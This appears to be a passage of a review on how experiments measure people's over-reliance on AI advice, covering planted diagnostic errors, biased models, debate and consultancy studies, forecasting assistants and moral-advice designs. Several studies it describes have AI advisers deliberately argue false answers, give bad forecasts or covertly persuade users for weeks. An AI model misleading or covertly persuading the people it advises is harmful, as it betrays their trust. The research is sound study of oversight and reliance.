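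The opening run of 10 correct suggestions also affects how to interpret Dratsch's results. The simulated system was right on 76% of the 50 mammograms, and a system with that accuracy would get its first 10 right only about 6% of the time. Radiologists who noticed the run had good reason to think the system was better than it was. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a system that has earned people's trust starts making mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that radiologists trust AI more than its record justifies.

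An experimenter who plants errors still needs a good answer key. A BI-RADS category isn't a diagnosis, so a biopsy can't fully settle whether a radiologist chose the right one, and disagreement among experts remains a problem.

### A model with a planted bias

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, planted errors that followed a rule. Their 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. An article from the researchers' university, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith), describes the cases as real.

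Participants judged the first two cases without AI advice. The next six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah, describes three biases, and each participant saw one of them. Depending on the bias, the model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of at least 30, or of COPD to patients whose X-ray had gone through a certain filter. Participants didn't know which model they were seeing. The researchers scored every judgement against a reference label for the case.

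Clinicians were right on 73.0% of judgements without AI. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. The 11.3-point drop understates the harm from the biased predictions, because only one of the three diagnoses in each case was biased. If accuracy on the other two stayed at the baseline, accuracy on the biased one fell by about 34 points. The Hospitalist reports that the loss came mainly from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have (lower specificity), as one would expect if they followed a model that overpredicted the condition.

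Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model. For the biased model, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, and Jabbour expected clinicians to notice. With heatmaps, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, which was 2.3 points less than without them. The confidence interval for that difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so it could be chance, and the heatmaps may have prevented more than half of the loss in accuracy or none of it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a more favourable result from another experiment with manipulated cases, in which heatmaps cut biased decisions by junior radiologists from 41.7% to 20.0%.

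The errors in Jabbour's study are more realistic than random ones, because real models also learn shortcuts and then fail on a whole group of patients. A clinician who works out the pattern can guard against it, which is impossible when errors are random. However, she has little chance of working it out from three cases.

### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors trained in AI would catch a chatbot's mistakes. The 44 participants in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got unmodified recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM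 Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes the patients as fictitious and reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

The patients in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) were invented, so no biopsy or later outcome could provide the answers. Instead, three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the responses with a rubric that experts had validated. The study's plan gave a point for each plausible diagnosis and more points for the evidence for and against it. The doctor's top choice earned two points if it was the best answer and one if it was only reasonable. This scoring allows for several acceptable answers, but makes it harder to say exactly when a doctor has relied on the AI wrongly.

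Doctors who got unmodified advice averaged 84.9%, and those who got errors in half their cases averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. As in Jabbour, the effect on the flawed cases alone is larger than the average difference. If the second group's scores on the error-free cases didn't change, they lost about 28 points on the flawed ones. The loss would be even larger among the doctors who consulted ChatGPT.

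Sánchez points out that every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The unmodified advice may also have contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, in which case the comparison underestimates the difference between good and bad advice.

### Errors at a natural rate

Planted errors are usually much more common than natural ones. Dratsch's study gave wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases, which Sánchez says is far more often than clinical systems do, and half of the cases with AI advice in Jabbour's study used a biased model. The high error rate affects estimates of the total harm from errors more than estimates of how people respond to each error. Dratsch's inexperienced readers would be right 62% of the time with a system that is wrong on 30% of cases, and 77% of the time with one that is wrong on 5%, if they behaved the same way with both.

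Trials of real systems measure that overall effect directly. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 105,000 women, in which radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. This is consistent with Dratsch's results, because an adviser that is usually right can help on average even if it does a lot of harm when it is wrong.

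An experimenter can collect an agent's own errors instead of planting them. For *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 physicians read 16 case descriptions based on real patients with confirmed diagnoses, and half of the physicians also saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each case. The list included the confirmed diagnosis in eight cases and omitted it in the other eight. A working system made these mistakes, though it still appears wrong half the time.

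Archives can also supply outcomes that took years to become known. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists a commercial AI system and mammograms from 2010 to 2013. Two years of follow-up had already shown which women had cancer. Half of the images came from women with cancer, whereas ordinary screening in the Swedish trial found about one cancer in 200 women. Radiologists who expect cancer in every second image may read differently from those who expect it once or twice a day, and the study was designed partly to test this.

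Natural errors include omissions, which experimenters can easily forget to plant. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British screening readers looked at 60 examinations. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A study that planted only false alarms would miss this kind of over-reliance, in which people treat the absence of a mark as advice that nothing is wrong.

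### Hiding the text

The experimenter can create a knowledge gap by letting the advisers read a text and keeping it from the participant. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did this with science fiction stories. It used reading-comprehension questions that all annotators with unlimited time had answered correctly, but most annotators with 45 seconds had got wrong. Each participant, called the judge, had to choose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one without reading the story.

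In one condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. In the other condition, two advisers debated, one for each answer. Advisers could quote short passages, and the software marked genuine quotations so the judge could rely on them. With human advisers, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

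Consultancy is an instance-level manipulation in which the adviser is right half of the time on average. A judge who always or never believed the adviser would therefore score 50%. A score of 74% means that judges sided with the adviser about 48 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In 91% of debates, their initial confidence in either answer was between 45% and 55%, so they started with almost no knowledge and must have learned something from the arguments and quotations.

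The result depended on who gave the advice. When GPT-4 played the advisers, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy. An earlier study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish and colleagues, 2022), also found no benefit from debate. Later work with hidden texts has been more positive. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate for 30 human judges. They chose the judges partly by how well they agreed with each other, which avoided using the answer key to select people who would do well.

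Hidden texts make the answer key dependable, but they put the judge in a different position from someone using a real chatbot. She can't look anything up, whereas someone who doubts a chatbot usually can. She also knows that the quotations she receives are genuine, whereas a chatbot can make quotations up. The first difference makes her task harder than real use and the second makes it easier, but an experimenter can't assume they cancel out.

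### Questions about the future

Nobody can look up the answer to a question about next month, and no AI can have memorised it. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 991 people each answered six forecasting questions and could chat with an AI assistant. One group's assistant had instructions based on the habits of unusually accurate human forecasters. Another group's assistant was told to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar events usually happen). A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

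Both of the stronger assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. When one question that produced extreme results was excluded, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the deliberately poor one by 29%.

The researchers could tell a model to forecast badly, but they couldn't check how badly it would do until the events had happened. The poor assistant was still a strong model that could supply facts and arguments, and participants may have shown good judgement by ignoring its worst suggestions. The study measured forecasting accuracy, so equal accuracy in the two groups doesn't show that they trusted their assistants equally, or that people can't tell good forecasting advice from bad.

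Six questions are also very few for comparing forecasters. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening. A good adviser forecasts 70% each time, and an overconfident one forecasts 90%.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Long-run average |
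|---|---|---|---|
| Good adviser | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Overconfident adviser | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The overconfident adviser does better whenever the event happens. If the events are independent, an experimenter who waits for six outcomes has a 42% chance of finding that this poor adviser has the better average. With 60 outcomes, the chance falls to about 3%.

The same table shows why over-reliance is hard to define here. As in Hullman's umbrella example, a 70% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. The experimenter can score forecasts on average over many questions, but she can't classify individual pieces of advice as right or wrong, which Schemmer's measures require.

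Waiting also delays feedback and bonuses. The experimenter can shorten the wait by asking about next week's events, but many questions people care about take longer to resolve.

### A task with made-up rules

The experimenter has the most control if she invents the task. For example, participants might have to say whether rock samples contain a fictional mineral called velite. Half of the samples are striped and half are plain. Velite is in 90% of the striped samples and 60% of the plain ones, and participants are told this in advance. Since velite is the better guess for both kinds, someone who goes by the pattern alone can be right at most 75% of the time.

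The experimenter then adds an adviser that is right on 80% of samples, whatever their pattern and whether or not they contain velite. For plain samples, participants should follow the adviser, because 80% is better than 60%. For striped samples, they should always answer "velite", even when the adviser disagrees. This policy is right on (90% + 80%)/2 = 85% of samples, and no policy can beat it.

Guo and colleagues used real hotel reviews, so they could only estimate a range for this kind of benchmark. An experimenter who creates the questions knows it exactly, because she chose the probabilities as well as the answers. If she also tells participants the adviser's accuracy and how she will score them, the task meets Hullman's standard for calling a poor decision a mistake.

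The drawback of an invented task is that it is only a proxy, an easily scored stand-in for the task the researcher cares about. It has no experts, because nobody has years of experience with velite. That matters because in Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the advice was wrong. Participants in an invented task also have no patients to worry about, no colleagues to ask, and no past cases to help them recognise a strange answer.

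A task can be partly invented. Qazi's patients were fictitious, but the doctors could still use real medical knowledge. Researchers could also count or calculate the answers for Bo and colleagues' jars of jellybeans and Huber and colleagues' Pacman games. A task that calls on more real knowledge resembles real work more closely, but it also gives experts more room to disagree about the correct answer. For example, a researcher may write a fictitious case with pneumonia in mind, while a doctor could reasonably read the same symptoms as heart failure.

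### Deception and suspicion

Experiments with planted errors usually involve some deception. Dratsch's participants received advice from a system that didn't exist, and Jabbour's didn't know that some predictions came from a biased model. Simulated agents like Dratsch's are useful because the experimenter can decide every suggestion in advance and give everyone the same ones. They are harder to build for conversations, since nobody can script the answer to every question. An experimenter can instruct a language model to give bad advice, but it may not follow the instruction reliably. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, some models abandoned a falsehood they had been told to defend.

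Whether participants must believe that the adviser is an AI probably depends on the task. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by about the same amount under both labels.

Participants can't fully consent to an experiment whose main feature is hidden from them. As a common compromise, researchers tell participants beforehand that some details must wait until the end, then explain the deception in a debriefing. Debriefing is especially important after planted errors, because a participant might otherwise remember a false medical claim as true. A consent form can also truthfully warn that the advice may contain mistakes. That warning may make people more careful, but many real chatbots carry a similar one.

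Suspicion can distort the measurement. If 30% of participants suspect a trick and accept only 10% of the wrong advice, while the rest accept 40%, the experimenter will report an overall rate of 31%. This understates how often unsuspecting people accept wrong advice. Debriefing makes the problem worse over time, because it teaches people who take part in many online studies to expect tricks.

Public registration can also reveal the manipulation to participants. The AEA RCT Registry published the plan for Qazi's trial on 30 April 2025, almost two months before the trial started. A field marked as hidden says that three of the six cases would be flawed, but the plan's abstract also mentions deliberate errors. A doctor who looked up the trial could have learned what to watch for. Probably few participants do this, but an experimenter can avoid the problem by keeping such details out of the public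 description until the trial is over.

Suspicion can also spread within an experiment. A doctor in Qazi's second group who noticed one absurd recommendation may have stopped trusting the sound ones too, so some of the group's loss may have come from doctors rejecting good advice. Researchers can check for this by comparing the two groups on only the cases with unaltered advice. They can also ask participants, before the debriefing, what they thought the study was about.

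Telling participants the rules avoids most of this deception. In consultancy, the experiment still works if the judge knows that the adviser may have to defend a false answer. But the judge is then playing a game against an adviser that may be lying, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for help usually expects it to try to be right.

### Do the results carry over to questions nobody can check?

There is a good argument that they do. In a test without feedback, Ines never sees the answer key, so she can't directly tell whether one exists. If two questions look the same to her and come with equally convincing advice, she should treat them the same way, even if the experimenter can mark only one of them.

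The argument fails if the two kinds of question look different, and they often do. Questions with reliable answer keys tend to have short answers and clear evidence. Sánchez finds that AI improved doctors' work in randomised trials of detection tasks, such as finding growths during a colonoscopy. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that the review covers, 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that doctors can check a marked growth by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation is a guess, because the trials used different kinds of AI, but it is a reason to doubt that people who rely well on AI for detection will also do so for diagnosis.

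Debate experiments allow a more direct comparison, because researchers have run them with and without a text that only the advisers can see. Reviewing this work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that debate has helped judges when the advisers had such a text. Without one, debate has not consistently beaten letting judges answer alone.

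Their own experiment hid no text. People recruited online judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially, and a language model played the advisers. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a single adviser. The groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so the gap between their final scores could be due to chance. The improvement within the debate group is better evidence that debate helps, but 57.6% is still far below the 84% that Michael and colleagues found. The two experiments used different judges, advisers and questions, so hidden texts can't explain the whole gap. Even so, an experimenter who had only the hidden-text result would have been too optimistic about how well people judge advice on unfamiliar science.

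Prior beliefs are another difference. A judge has no opinion about the plot of a story she hasn't read, but many people have firm opinions about vaccines. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19 with judges who held such opinions, and human judges were right 70.1% of the time. Because these claims are contested, they are closer than a hidden story is to the disputes people bring to chatbots, and they still have answers.

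An experimenter can also test whether questions with and without known answers are similar by mixing them in the same session. Switch rates and confidence ratings don't require an answer key, so she can compare them across the two sets. If people switch much more often on the questions she can't mark, she shouldn't assume that the over-reliance she measured on the marked questions applies to them. If the rates match, the assumption is more plausible, though people could still be following good advice on one set and bad advice on the other.

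Questions of value pose a harder problem, because an experimenter can't plant an error in advice about whether to forgive a friend unless she first decides which advice is wrong.

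## What can be learned where no answer is agreed?

People already take a lot of advice that nobody can score as right or wrong. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people who talked to an AI for 20 minutes reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that over-reliance may matter more in life choices and ethical judgments than in medicine or programming. Even without an agreed answer, an experimenter can sometimes prove that such advice misled some of her participants, though not which ones.

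### Opposite advice for two groups

In this design, one randomly assigned group receives advice for an option and another receives advice against it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, got both kinds of advice from ChatGPT. Two weeks after its release, they asked it repeatedly whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, changing the wording and starting a new conversation each time. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it, and the researchers kept three of each.

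They then recruited 1,851 people in the United States and gave each a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger into its path. Participants read one of ChatGPT's answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser, and then judged whether the sacrifice was right.

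In both versions, people approved of the sacrifice more often after reading advice for it, and the adviser's label made little difference. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports that when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT, 63% approved after advice for the sacrifice and 25% after advice against it. A new experiment produced a similar gap, with 70% and 27% approving.

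The 2023 results cover only the 767 participants (41%) who could later identify both their adviser and its advice. The researchers registered this rule beforehand, but excluding people after they have read the advice can undo the random assignment, because people whom the advice persuaded may remember it better. If the other 59% ignored the advice, the gap among all participants would have been about 16 points instead of 38.

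### A lower bound on misleading advice

Suppose 50% of people favour an option when given no advice, 70% when advised to choose it, and 35% when advised against it. Nobody knows whether the option is right, but it must be either right or wrong.

| | If the option is right | If the option is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice for it (50% to 70%) | 20 points towards the right answer | 20 points towards the wrong answer |
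| Advice against it (50% to 35%) | 15 points towards the wrong answer | 15 points towards the right answer |

So in one of the two groups, the advice moved people at least 15 points towards the wrong answer. In general, if b is the share who favour the option unadvised, f the share after advice for it and g the share after advice against it:

minimum movement towards the wrong answer = the smaller of (f − b) and (b − g)

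The 15 points are a net change, so more people may have changed their minds if some moved in the opposite direction. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 14 points.

The same table shows why Krügel and colleagues go too far when they conclude that ChatGPT "corrupts rather than improves" moral judgment. The advice misled some people, but it may have helped slightly more. If advice in both directions sways people, one group moves towards the right answer and the other away from it. In the invented example, average accuracy across the two groups would rise from 50% to 52.5% if the option is right and fall to 47.5% if it is wrong.

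Krügel's experiment also had no unadvised group, so it can't provide the lower bound. If 25% of people would have approved of pushing the stranger without advice, only the advice in favour had any effect, and if pushing is right, that advice misled nobody. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, made this criticism and collected answers from 111 unadvised people in Japan. Of these, 50.5% approved of the sacrifice in the switch version and 22.5% in the bridge version. Another 1,814 people each received advice on one of four problems. The advice moved answers in both directions in the switch version but had no significant effect in the bridge version. The comparison is rough, because Ikeda surveyed the unadvised people three weeks earlier and asked them about all four problems.

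Another problem asked people to choose between a male surgeon with 20 years' experience and a female surgeon with 30. Advice to choose the man made more people choose him, but advice to choose the woman had little effect. When advice works in only one direction, the lower bound is zero. Only 21.6% of people who received no advice chose the man, so there was little room for advice to reduce that share. Experimenters should therefore look for questions that divide unadvised people about evenly.

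*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) found another one-sided effect, in which people followed AI advice that promoted dishonesty but not advice that promoted honesty. The bound is again zero, but the experimenter hardly needs it because most people would agree about which advice was worse.

A neutral chatbot is a poor substitute for a control group that gets no advice. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss obscure political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral version moved members of both parties in a liberal direction. The liberal version seemed to have no effect because the researchers compared it with the neutral version, which had already moved people the same way.

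*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 274 people were randomly assigned to judge 20 dilemmas alone or discuss them with one of two chatbots. One chatbot argued from moral rules and the other from consequences. The researchers estimated how strongly each person's answers favoured the best overall consequences. This tendency was 0.67 standard deviations stronger in people who talked to the consequence-based chatbot than in those who judged alone, and 0.75 weaker in people who talked to the rule-based one.

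The argument for the lower bound also works on a scale like this. If there is an ideal weight to give to consequences, at least one of the two chatbots moved its group's average further from it. The rule-based chatbot did so by 0.75 if the ideal is at or above the unadvised average, and the other chatbot did so by 0.67 if the ideal is below it.

### If there is no single right answer

The lower bound assumes that exactly one answer is right and that it is the same for everyone. In personal advice, the right answer often differs between people. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension choices, gave some participants GPT-4 Turbo's recommendation of an aggressive portfolio and others GPT-4o's recommendation of a more conservative one. An aggressive portfolio might suit a 30-year-old with savings but not someone about to retire. If each recommendation persuaded only the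 people it suited, everyone who switched was right to do so.

The assumption also fails if both answers are acceptable, or if moral questions have no true answers. Even then, people's verdicts depended on which advice they were arbitrarily assigned. In the invented example, the two groups differed by 35 points only because the experimenter gave them different advice, whatever the right answer is and whatever people would have said without advice.

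The participants may still have reasoned well. Someone who hears a good argument for one side may sensibly move towards it, and the participants didn't know that others were hearing the opposite. But the experimenter chose the recommendation at random, so it carried no information about the right answer. Participants could only have learned something from the reasons given for it.

Two experiments suggest that giving reasons with advice did little to make it more persuasive. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 663 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop online for $300 after promising it to an uncle for $200. A chatbot recommended the selfish option. Giving plausible reasons made it no more persuasive than restating the dilemma after its recommendation. Absurd reasons, such as that an underpriced laptop might feel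 unappreciated, pushed people about 7 points away from that option on a 100-point scale. *Justification optional*, the published version of Krügel's later experiment, also found that 1,269 participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them.

### What opposite advice can't show

An experimenter who finds the 15-point lower bound still doesn't know which group the advice misled, so she can't tell participants afterwards which of them should reconsider.

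She also can't show that people relied on the adviser too little. Suppose exactly one answer is right. Of the group that got the right advice, 30% rejected it if the option is right, and 35% if it is wrong. This would usually be counted as under-reliance. But the adviser was right half the time, as random guessing would be, so these people had no general reason to follow it.

For the same reason, the results don't show how people would treat a better adviser. An experimenter can't build an adviser that is right on 80% of moral dilemmas without knowing the answers. Landes and colleagues tried something similar in another experiment with 490 people, varying how sensible the chatbot's earlier advice was. The good version gave useful answers to participants' own questions, while the bad one, for instance, told someone with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and buy three kinds of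 potted plant. Both versions then gave the same prepared advice about a moral dilemma.

Participants noticed the difference, rating the quality of the good version's advice at 38 and the bad version's at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. Yet generous and selfish advice pushed their answers 24 points apart when it came from the good version and 29 points apart when it came from the bad one, a difference that could easily be chance. They followed the bad version's advice despite noticing its poor quality, whereas students without feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues mostly failed to notice that their adviser was unreliable. However, the bad version was irrelevant rather than wrong, and participants could see that its final advice was on topic.

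Such a design also can't show how often people encounter one-sided advice. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez and Nikolovski (2026) assigned some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Experiments that make everyone read the advice resemble that single conversation.

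### Substitutes for a right answer

An experimenter could score the adviser on consistency instead of correctness. Krügel and colleagues call consistency "an uncontroversial ethical requirement", and an inconsistent adviser cannot always be right. If it says yes 70% of the time when asked the same yes-or-no question, and one answer is right, it is right either 70% or 30% of the time. But an adviser that always says yes may always be wrong, and scoring by consistency would still reward it.

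The experimenter must also decide which changes to a question should not affect the answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the verdicts of four models were fairly stable when superficial details changed but highly sensitive to the point of view from which a story was told. That looks like a fault, because the underlying conflict stayed the same. A result in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is harder to judge. Asked how to divide £97 between a person and a malaria charity, ChatGPT-5.5 gave everything to the charity all 20 times. When it advised real people, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70. The difference could be inconsistency or sensible attention to the person it was advising.

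Scoring the quality of the adviser's reasons would reward a skilful case for the wrong answer. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed how easily a model can produce one. For each of eight dilemmas, they had GPT-5.5 argue for each option from each of the two conflicting values. For example, a parent who cares most about family could turn down a promotion to be with the children, or accept it because the money would help care for them.

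People who rate the reasons given for advice may also be rating the advice itself. In Landes's first experiment, the same model wrote generous and selfish advice of the same length, but participants rated the quality of the generous advice at 79 out of 100 and the selfish advice at 39. The generous arguments may have been better, but we can't use the ratings to separate that from a preference for generosity.

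Another option is to score people by whether they agree with a panel. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* scored people by whether they moved to the consensus view of academic economists. On a question like whether to forgive a friend, this method would reward people for adopting the panel's values and count a well-founded dissent as a mistake.

The experimenter could instead ask participants weeks later whether they still agree with their decision. This allows for differences between people, but it would count any lasting persuasion as a success. In an earlier experiment by Lyu and colleagues, with 124 people, both chatbots' effects lasted at least two weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot could make 53 people's moral judgments either stricter or more lenient, and that both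 effects were larger two weeks later. If people on both sides stand by their new views and only one view is right, some of them are endorsing a mistake.

People are also poor at recognizing what changed their minds. In Krügel's 2023 experiment, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read.

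### Something to lose without an answer key

When there are no agreed correct answers, an experimenter can't give participants a financial stake by paying them for answering correctly. Krügel's participants received $1.25 regardless of what they decided about the trolley problem.

An experimenter can restore some risk by giving the decision real consequences. In an experiment by Maier and colleagues with 572 participants, those making a decision were entered in a lottery for £97. They chose how much of the prize they would give to charity if they won, either alone or after a text conversation with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. People rated the AI 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers, but their donations didn't differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking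 to a person and £30.40 without advice.

This is not clear evidence that people ignored the AI, because following its advice often meant changing nothing. The AI affirmed what the person was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Assigning one AI to argue for giving more and another for giving less would make reliance easier to see. Even then, someone who gives away £30 because of an AI's advice loses £30 whether the advice was good or bad.

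Another approach is to pay people according to other participants' answers. The simplest version pays everyone who agrees with the majority, but this gives people with unusual opinions a reason to hide them. Drazen Prelec proposed a better one in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each participant gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. One part of the payment rewards accurate predictions. The other rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

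score for an answer = log(actual share who gave it / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose all participants predict that 25% will approve of pushing the stranger, and 40% do. With natural logarithms, the answer "approve" scores log(40/25) = 0.47 and "disapprove" scores log(60/75) = −0.22. The minority answer scores higher because participants underestimated how many would give it.

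This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. If Ines approves of pushing the stranger, she will usually give a higher estimate of how many people approve than someone who disapproves would. She should therefore think the group's predictions underestimate how common her view is, and expect her real opinion to score highest. Prelec proved that honest answers maximise a person's expected score if everyone else is honest, the group is large, and people start from shared background beliefs and draw the same conclusions from holding the same opinion.

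The payment depends only on participants' answers and predictions, so it doesn't reward being right. If the right answer to the bridge dilemma were the opposite of what everyone supposes, nobody's payment would change. A participant who is persuaded by bad advice and honestly reports her new opinion loses nothing by having trusted the adviser. The method therefore gives people a reason to report their views sincerely, but it doesn't create the risk that a test of trust needs.

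Prelec and two colleagues later used a related idea to find correct answers, in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who know better expect most others to get it wrong, so the correct answer is more popular than predicted. The researchers could look up the capital to confirm that the method worked. On a moral question, a view may be more popular than predicted because its supporters know something or because they keep quiet about it, and researchers can't look up which explanation is right.
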